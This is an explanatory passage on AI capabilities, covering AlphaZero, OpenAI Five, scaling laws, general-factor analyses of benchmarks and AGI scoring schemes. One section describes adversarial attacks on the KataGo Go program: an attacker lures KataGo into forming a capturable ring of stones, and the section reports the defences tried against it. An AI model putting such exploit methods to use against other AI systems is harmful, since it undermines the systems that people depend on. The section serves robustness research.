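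Some people were already asking whether such victories would lead to much broader ones. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects interviews about the future of AI that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted with researchers between 2011 and 2013. Kruel asked whether AI would ever "overwhelmingly outperform humans at typical academic research", as it might soon do at trivia contests. He also asked when AI would be roughly as good as people, "or better, perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and whether such a system could make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or a few years. Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI, gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

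Kruel's interviewees were not a representative sample, and some of his questions rested on large assumptions. But the words "perhaps unevenly" allowed for a mix of strong and weak abilities like that of today's models. Watson's success did little to bring those models about, and the language models that now prove theorems share almost none of Watson's design.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The next famous victory came in the board game Go. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so the number of possible continuations grows much faster. Programmers had also failed to write a good formula for scoring a position. AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, instead used neural networks that learned first from human games and then from games the program played against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its successor,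 AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat that version 100–0.

At the end of 2017, Silver and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero. They gave it the rules and the layout of the board, but no examples of good play and no advice on strategy. Its network starts with random parameters *θ*. For any position *s*, it calculates

(**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*)

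where **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and *v* is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Suppose there are three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Before choosing a move in training, the program runs 800 simulations, which together build a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play. At every step it favours moves that the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that have had few visits. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program includes the new value in the average for each move that led there. A move that looked good at first but leads to bad positions is therefore visited less and less often.

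Suppose the three moves end up with 200, 560 and 40 visits. Dividing by the total, 800, gives new probabilities of 0.25, 0.7 and 0.05, which make up the search result, **π**. The program picks its move at random with those probabilities, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then determine the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.

Every position in the game becomes a training example with two targets. The network's probabilities **p** should have matched the search result **π**, and its estimate *v* should have matched the final result *z*. The measure of error is

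*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ ln *p*ₐ + *c*‖*θ*‖²

where the sum runs over all moves *a*, and the last term discourages large parameters. In the example, the middle term is 1.09 and would fall to 0.75 if the network gave the search's probabilities itself. If *v* was 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44.

The method works because a search that looks ahead usually gives better probabilities than the network does alone. Training moves the network's first guess towards the search result, so the next search starts from a better guess and looks further ahead. Training also uses the final results of the games, so the network learns what actually wins. It can learn from these results even at the start, because some of the nearly random early games end in a win for one side.

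Nearly all of the hardware used to train AlphaZero produced practice games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 to adjust the network. In chess, AlphaZero played about 1,360 games a second.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent in a 100-game match | Stockfish | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training |
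| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

The trained program needed only four TPUs to play. Its network directed the search towards a few promising moves, so it examined 80,000 chess positions per second while Stockfish examined 70 million.

### OpenAI Five

In board games, both players see everything and take turns. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own side, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play Dota 2, chose an action from at least 8,000 options about every eighth of a second, or roughly 20,000 times a game. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

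*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system with a network of about 159 million parameters and no tree search. A copy of the network controlled each of the five heroes. The system learned from self-play, with 80 per cent of games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older versions, so that it would not forget how to beat earlier strategies. Training rewarded it for winning and for smaller achievements such as collecting resources, because a single reward at the end of such a long game would give it very little to learn from.

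Between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs ran the games, while up to 1,440 GPUs chose the actions and up to 1,536 more adjusted the parameters. At the peak, each adjustment used 2.9 million time steps, or about four and a half days of play. The system needed so much play because it learned little from each part of it. In an experiment early in training, using the same data two or three times instead of once halved the speed of learning.

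Adjusting the network had taken about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP by the time of the match, roughly 1/1,500 of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. This figure excludes the machines that played the games and chose the actions, which together cost about twice as much as the machines that adjusted the network.

OG had agreed to a restricted version of Dota 2. The full game had 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five could play with and against only 17 of them. OpenAI also removed the items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts, not the network, decided which items to buy. The network received lists of numbers describing the game instead of images of the screen.

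Some of these limits may have been chosen for convenience. Berner and colleagues trained small versions of the system with 80 heroes, and these learned only about 20 per cent more slowly than versions with 17. But the test covered only the early part of training, and nobody showed that the full system could beat champions with all 117 heroes.

OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 that the human team abandoned. Without those, it won 99.0 per cent. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams.

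### What these tasks have in common

Chess, Go, shogi and Dota 2 have fixed rules that a computer can apply exactly. A program can simulate many thousands of games at a time, with little computation for each, and every game ends with a clear result that no person has to judge. More hardware therefore lets a system practice more, and it can keep improving long after it has passed the best human play. Companies now rely on a similar advantage when they train language models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

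Watson fits this description only partly. Nobody could simulate new quiz shows with new facts, but the game had fixed rules, and past clues came with answers. Cancer treatment fits it much less well. A system can't be trained on 44 million simulated patients in nine hours, because no simulator predicts accurately enough how each would respond to treatment.

Berner and colleagues suggested that the same techniques could solve any continuous game between two opposing teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the game could run in parallel. That is a very large family of tasks, but it leaves out most human work.

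Even within these games, the rules were not always as fixed as the method required. The publisher of Dota 2 kept releasing new versions, and OpenAI's engineers also changed the network and its inputs. The engineers therefore developed techniques, which they called surgery, for fitting the old parameters into a changed network without losing its skill, and used them more than twenty times in ten months. Skill did carry over from one version to the next, but a new network later trained from scratch on the final version, using about a fifth of the computation, won over 98 per cent of its games against the repeatedly modified one.

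### A general method is not a general system

"AlphaZero" can refer to a training method or to the programs it produced. The method is fairly general. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of randomness they added to encourage the program to try unusual moves. But they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters each time, and each network played only the game it was trained on.

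A chess network could not process a Go position. Its input describes an 8 × 8 board and its output covers 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network's input describes a 19 × 19 board and its output covers 362 possible moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, counts AlphaZero as a form of general learning, though limited to three games, but notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

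An engineer with a new board game may care more about the method, because it saves designing another program by hand, but the engineer still has to supply the rules, a suitable representation of the board, and enough hardware to play millions more games. A general system would already have at least some of the skill, or would learn the new game faster because it had played others. AlphaZero's results in three games are evidence that its method is general, but they provide very little evidence about whether one network could learn all three.

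### Beating a superhuman Go program

Even within its one game, a superhuman program can have weaknesses that a beginner would not. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned largely by AlphaZero's method, and its largest networks take up less than a gigabyte. Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's strongest players, won a match against it 2–1 in 2026, but with a two-stone head start, a large advantage at that level.

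In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own side of the games. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the parameters.

Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind. A simple rule about passing stopped this attack. The team then trained a second attacker with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops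 sharply only one move before the capture.

The second attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, enough to make KataGo stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attacker's strategy from records of its games and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

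KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the practice games from positions with such rings. This worked well against the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. The table shows the results for ring attacks, including one from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. The attackers differ from row to row.

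| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, still more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
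| Vision transformer, no defence | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. A new attacker with less than 5 per cent of the computation of the nine-round KataGo won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought that with far more training of this kind, KataGo might take too much computation to beat. They also acknowledged that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so we can't infer from the win rates how often other superhuman systems have such a flaw.

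Researchers are not sure why rings cause so much trouble. In a forum discussion titled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that KataGo had learned a shortcut for judging whether stones are safe, based on passing information between neighbouring points. Such a shortcut would be right in over 99.9 per cent of cases, so training would seldom penalise it. Wu thought KataGo's type of network made this more likely, but the vision transformer has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that always faces an opponent with its own habits may rarely encounter positions that would expose its mistakes.

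Human players need very little practice to avoid the trap. According to Tseng and colleagues, the defence is easy to explain to a novice, and small variations between ring attacks hardly matter to people. KataGo trained on many examples and learned to stop the attacks it had seen, but it did not reliably stop slightly different ones.

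## Why can one large network do many tasks, and do its abilities rise together?

AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. A single language model can train on recipes, contracts, proofs, computer programs and records of chess games, because people have already written them all as text. How good it becomes at each depends on what it has to learn in order to predict that kind of text.

### What a network has to learn to predict text

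Training a network to predict text pushes it towards many skills, because each skill lowers the same measure of error. After "The capital of Kenya is", a network that has learned the fact can put nearly all its probability on "Nairobi", for an error close to zero, while one that has only learned to expect a city might give Nairobi a probability of 0.01, for an error of 4.6. Similarly, knowing how to multiply helps a network predict what follows "17 × 23 =", and following the clues helps it predict the last chapter of a detective story. Nobody has to label these passages as geography, arithmetic or reasoning.

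Every training passage adjusts the same parameters. A calculation that works out whom "she" refers to is useful in novels, news reports and court judgments, so training strengthens it far more often than one that helps with only a single passage. A network with a trillion parameters also has no room to memorise 17 trillion tokens word for word, so training favours calculations it can reuse.

A network trained to predict moves in a board game can learn to represent the board because doing so helps it predict. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the next move in written lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to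 moves that were legal on the new board.

A network can predict accurately without having learned something so useful. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their positions well. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. This would have been easy if the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, but its answers implied a law nothing like Newton's. It had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits and were little use for anything else. KataGo's developer suspected that shortcuts also explained his program's trouble with rings of stones.

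### Picking up a task from the input

A network that only continues text can do a task if the right continuation is the answer. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) used this in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2. They ended news articles with "TL;DR:", which often comes before a summary on the internet, and GPT-2 wrote summaries. These were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. But GPT-2's score fell by 6.4 points without the cue, so it had learned what kind of text usually follows those letters.

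The user can also put worked examples in the input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, had to recover a word after a random punctuation mark or space was inserted between its letters. It succeeded 8 per cent of the time with an instruction alone, 45 per cent with one example and 67 per cent with many. But when asked to recover words spelled backwards, it got under 1 per cent right however many examples it had. One likely reason is that it received words as tokens, which hide the individual letters.

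Researchers understand part of the mechanism. Modern language models are transformers, networks whose attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes one kind of head that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a passage and the latest word is "Mrs", the head finds the earlier "Mrs", looks up what followed it, and raises the probability of "Dalloway". These heads form during a short period early in training, just when models become much better at using earlier text. In very small models, removing the heads showed that they caused much of this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared together.

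Examples in a prompt don't necessarily teach the model anything new. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models examples with randomly chosen labels, such as a glowing film review marked "negative", and accuracy barely fell. The examples mainly showed which task to do, which the models could already do. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, then reversed every label. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, but large ones tended to follow it, so the large models could pick up a rule that contradicted their pretraining.

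### Does training on one skill improve another?

Researchers can test for transfer by training otherwise similar models on different material and comparing them on a task that none of them practised. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) did this for pretraining. Models trained on both ordinary text and computer code did up to 8.2 per cent better at reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2 per cent better on tests of world knowledge than a model trained only on ordinary text. These gains are relative and modest, whereas performance on code itself improved twelvefold.

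Training after pretraining has more mixed effects on a model's other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. Because the models differed in many ways, the team then ran a controlled experiment, training a single model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. One version learned to imitate worked solutions, while another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved at other kinds of tasks, but imitation often made the model worse at them. Since both versions were trained on the same subject, the difference came from the training method. Imitation also changed the network's internal activity much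 more than reinforcement learning did, even on text unrelated to mathematics.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared training on six subject areas, using 92,000 problems with checkable answers. Models improved easily at mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pretraining text, when they practised a different area. Logic puzzles, simulating what a program would do, and reasoning about tables are rare in pretraining text, and models improved meaningfully at each of these only by practising that same task.

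That pattern has two possible explanations. Practice in mathematics may teach methods that also work in coding, such as breaking a problem into steps and checking the result. Alternatively, the model may have learned to code in pretraining, and any practice at careful reasoning brings the skill out. If so, a gain in coding shows little about whether mathematics teaches programming. The second explanation also accounts for the lack of improvement in rarer skills. Under either explanation, training a language model in one skill improves some of its other skills but not all of them.

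### A law for the average

Developers in the early 2020s had to decide how to divide a training budget between a larger network and more text. To find out, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens in the test text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. From their runs, the researchers estimated the constants as *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore removes about a fifth of the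 second term, and doubling the training text removes a little less than a fifth of the third.

Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. For Gopher, the formula's second term is about 0.05 and its third is 0.25, so more text could lower the loss much more than more parameters could. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computation. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

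*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from a graph in the original paper and got *E* = 1.82, *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.37. It also pointed out that the original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. With the new constants, the predicted losses are 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a smaller gap in the same direction. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the formula for developers who run out of new text. It found that repeating the same text up to four times was almost as good as adding new text, but further repeats helped less and less. Neither version covers reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the progress.

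People who hold the scaling hypothesis, that larger networks and more data will eventually be enough for AGI, often cite smooth curves like this one. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall while a particular skill stays the same. If the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.90 on 99 per cent of the text but stays at 3.00 on the 1 per cent that needs some rare skill, the average still falls from 2.01 to about 1.91.

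| | Loss on 99% of the text | Loss on the other 1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.010 |
| After, rare skill unchanged | 1.90 | 3.00 | 1.911 |
| After, rare skill much worse | 1.90 | 4.00 | 1.921 |

The average falls by almost as much in the last row as in the one above it. A large improvement in the rare skill would be just as hard to see, since cutting its loss from 3.00 to 1.00 lowers the average by only 0.02. Large changes in test scores can also accompany small changes in loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60 per cent and Chinchilla nearly 68, although their predicted losses differ by only 0.05. A model's abilities therefore have to be tested separately to find out whether they rise together.

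### One factor behind many scores

Suppose a researcher has a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The correlation between two tests is 1 if the models' scores rise perfectly in step, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls as the other rises. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for all the correlations in the table. In the simplest case there is only one, called *G*, and a model's score on test *i* (measured from the average, in units of the typical spread) is

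score*ᵢ* = *λᵢG* + *uᵢ*

Here *λᵢ*, the loading, is how strongly test *i* depends on *G*, and *uᵢ* is the part specific to that test. If the *u*'s are unrelated, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test's scores that *G* accounts for. In this example, the shares are 81 per cent for the first test and 64 per cent for the second. Charles Spearman introduced the idea in 1904, after noticing that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others.

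Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, were among the first to apply factor analysis to language models, once there were enough models to compare. Across 29 models, they found three positively correlated factors, for comprehension, reasoning and basic language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and subject knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in scores.

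Later studies also find a single dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one factor also dominates eight tests in Danish. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks, and with a related method that tends to give higher percentages. The same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This is weak evidence that coding and knowledge are separate, because MMLU-Pro was not one of the five benchmarks and the paper's correlations could be based on as few as five models.

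The choice of tests affects all of these results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* presents its 75 per cent figure partly as a warning that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. If nearly every test rewards written knowledge and reasoning, a general factor will emerge, but it will not show anything about abilities such as controlling a robot.

### Ability or shared training?

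Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether the factor indicates general intelligence or achievement, meaning what a system has learned from its training. The statistics can't show which. A company could sell a bundle of separate programs for chess, translation and arithmetic, and improve all three each year. A researcher who tested ten years of bundles would find that the scores rose together almost perfectly, and factor analysis would produce a strong general factor. But the programs would share no code, and the factor would only measure how much work the company had done by each release.

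Language models could resemble that company's bundles to some extent, since a developer with more money can afford a larger network, more text of every kind and more practice problems. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns, but concluded that other characteristics must matter too. Models are also less independent of one another than people are, because developers often make several models by retraining one.

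Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman that a general factor would appear even if the mind had no general ability, as long as each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. The transfer experiments in language models fit this account, since practice at mathematics helps with coding but not with every kind of puzzle. So the general factor in language models probably reflects both calculations that many tasks share and developers improving everything at once, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

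### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single scale can be useful whatever causes the scores to rise together. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. No model has been tested on all of them, and old benchmarks become useless for comparing new models once most score near 100 per cent. Epoch AI therefore estimates how hard each benchmark is from models that have been tested on several. The scale can then link an old model to the latest one, even if they have no benchmark in common, when a model released between them shares a benchmark with each.

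The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *d*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how steeply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. With *s* = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one four units above it 98 per cent. Epoch AI fits these values to bring predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

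Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope unchanged and re-estimates the model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field (*Domain-specific ECI*). A mathematics score of 170 therefore means that a model does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. Because the method ties every field to the pace of the overall index, these scores can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering.

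Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall in September 2026, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. By Epoch AI's figures, the best overall score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the six-point gap between Astra's two fields equals about five months of progress. Astra's two-point overall lead is less certain, because Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for several leading models of 2024 and 2025 were three to five points wide, and Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, had Astra and Fable 5.1 level on 9 September.

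The difference between the two companies' models looks more lasting. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better at software engineering than their overall scores suggested, and that Claude's weakness in mathematics might be shrinking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on 206 professional tasks in eleven fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

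A new model can get worse at part of a job while improving at the rest. In Artificial Analysis's test of long office assignments, GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a chess-style rating. Astra did better on analysis but worse on presentation, where Sol still ranked first among all models.

### Studies that find no link

Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* that narrow and broad abilities are disconnected in language models, which seems incompatible with a general factor. They gave six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, 1,000 questions from the American bar exam and 240 items testing logic and probability. The correlations between legal and reasoning scores within each model were between −0.11 and 0.29, and none was statistically significant.

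The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The reported significance levels imply that each correlation rests on only about seven pairs of scores, and with seven pairs even a correlation of 0.7 would not count as significant. More importantly, a correlation within one model can't show whether models that are better at law are also better at reasoning. For that one has to compare the models with one another:

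| Model | Law | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.6 | 61.3 |
| Claude 2 | 59.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 | 55.6 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 1 | 41.7 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Mistral | 36.5 | 31.8 |

Across the six models, the two columns have a correlation of about 0.83. Six models are too few for a precise figure, but the data fit a general factor better than no general factor. The data can't show whether training in law improves reasoning, because the researchers did not train any of the models.

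*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) raises a better objection. It compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test intelligence, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably get better ratings, or better scores on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. This may be partly because the models were too similar in general ability. Height matters a lot in basketball, but among professionals, who are nearly all tall, it is a poor guide to who scores most. Similarly, a general factor can separate a 2023 model from a 2026 one but be little help in choosing between the two best current models.

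Dhar and colleagues also argue that we can measure how general a model is without assuming an inner quantity called intelligence. They define generality, in its simplest form, as a model's average performance over a range of tasks. This definition would work equally well for the imaginary company's bundle of programs. But they point out that two models with the same average can be very different, since one may fail only at the hardest tasks and the other at trivial ones.

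### Rising together and staying uneven

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, whereas a jagged profile is a difference between a model and people. Some invented scores show how both can be large at once:

| | Proving theorems | Writing software | Planning a wedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from 2024 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Model from 2025 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Model from 2026 | 95 | 80 | 30 |
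| Typical adult | 2 | 5 | 80 |

The three models rank in the same order on every test, and scores on each pair of tests correlate above 0.98, so one factor accounts for almost all the variation in scores. Yet the 2026 model is far better than the typical adult at two tasks and far worse at the third. The gap between a model's best and worst scores has also grown from 15 points to 65, even as all three scores rose.

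The ECI would not show this, because it measures a benchmark's difficulty by how well other models do. If every model is bad at planning weddings, the index counts wedding planning as a hard benchmark, and a score of 30 on it may be what a good model should get. A model could therefore have the same ECI in every field and still be far better in some fields than in others by human standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of employees.

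## How can an uneven set of abilities be measured?

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not compare models with people, so it cannot show whether a model is uneven by human standards. Researchers have tried both testing machines on a list of human abilities and scoring machines against people who did the same tasks.

### The AGI score

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which turns the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence into a test for machines. The paper uses the theory to list what a well-educated adult can do. Psychologists built the theory by applying factor analysis to more than a century of test results. It puts general intelligence at the top, a small number of broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Almost all the major IQ tests now follow it.

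The AGI score uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent, and divides each into narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), working out what other people know or believe (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1), which means discovering an unstated sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". Many of the tests are easy for people. In one test of long-term memory, the system must summarise the ending of a story it read the day before. The paper specifies the skills but not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

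| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

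A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked in these tests. Neither model could store anything new for later. Both lost 4 of the 10 points for retrieval because they often made up facts.

The total depends on the weights. Counting knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics twice would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to 66 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

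The score is also of little use for judging current models, because the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but would not reach 100 per cent. Several other models have since overtaken GPT-5.4.

### What an average hides

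A system could score 90 per cent in total while scoring zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, compare the result to amnesia, and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the whole product zero. The table shows what would happen to GPT-5's result if only its score for memory storage changed, with each ability now marked out of 100:

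| Memory storage | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 |
| 1 | 57 | 39 |
| 10 | 58 | 49 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 |
| 100 | 67 | 61 |

The plain average barely differs between a system with no memory and one with poor memory. The geometric mean is too sensitive, because it jumps from 0 to 39 when the memory score rises by a single point, and no memory test is accurate enough to justify such a large change.

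Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between them. Both belong to a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*M*ₚ = ( (*s*₁ᵖ + … + *sₙ*ᵖ) / *n* )^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the plain average, and as *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. Below 0 it is stricter still, and for very negative *p* it is close to the lowest score. Fourati takes the average of *M*ₚ over every *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent and GPT-5 a score of 24. (The calculation starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, from an earlier version of the AGI score.)

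Fourati argues that 24 per cent is more realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things, and an easier set of puzzles would have supported a higher figure.

Negative exponents also cause division by zero when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The paper therefore reports GPT-5's geometric mean as 16 per cent instead of 0. The replacement works out to 0.0001 per cent, and a replacement of 1 per cent would have given a mean of 39 per cent.

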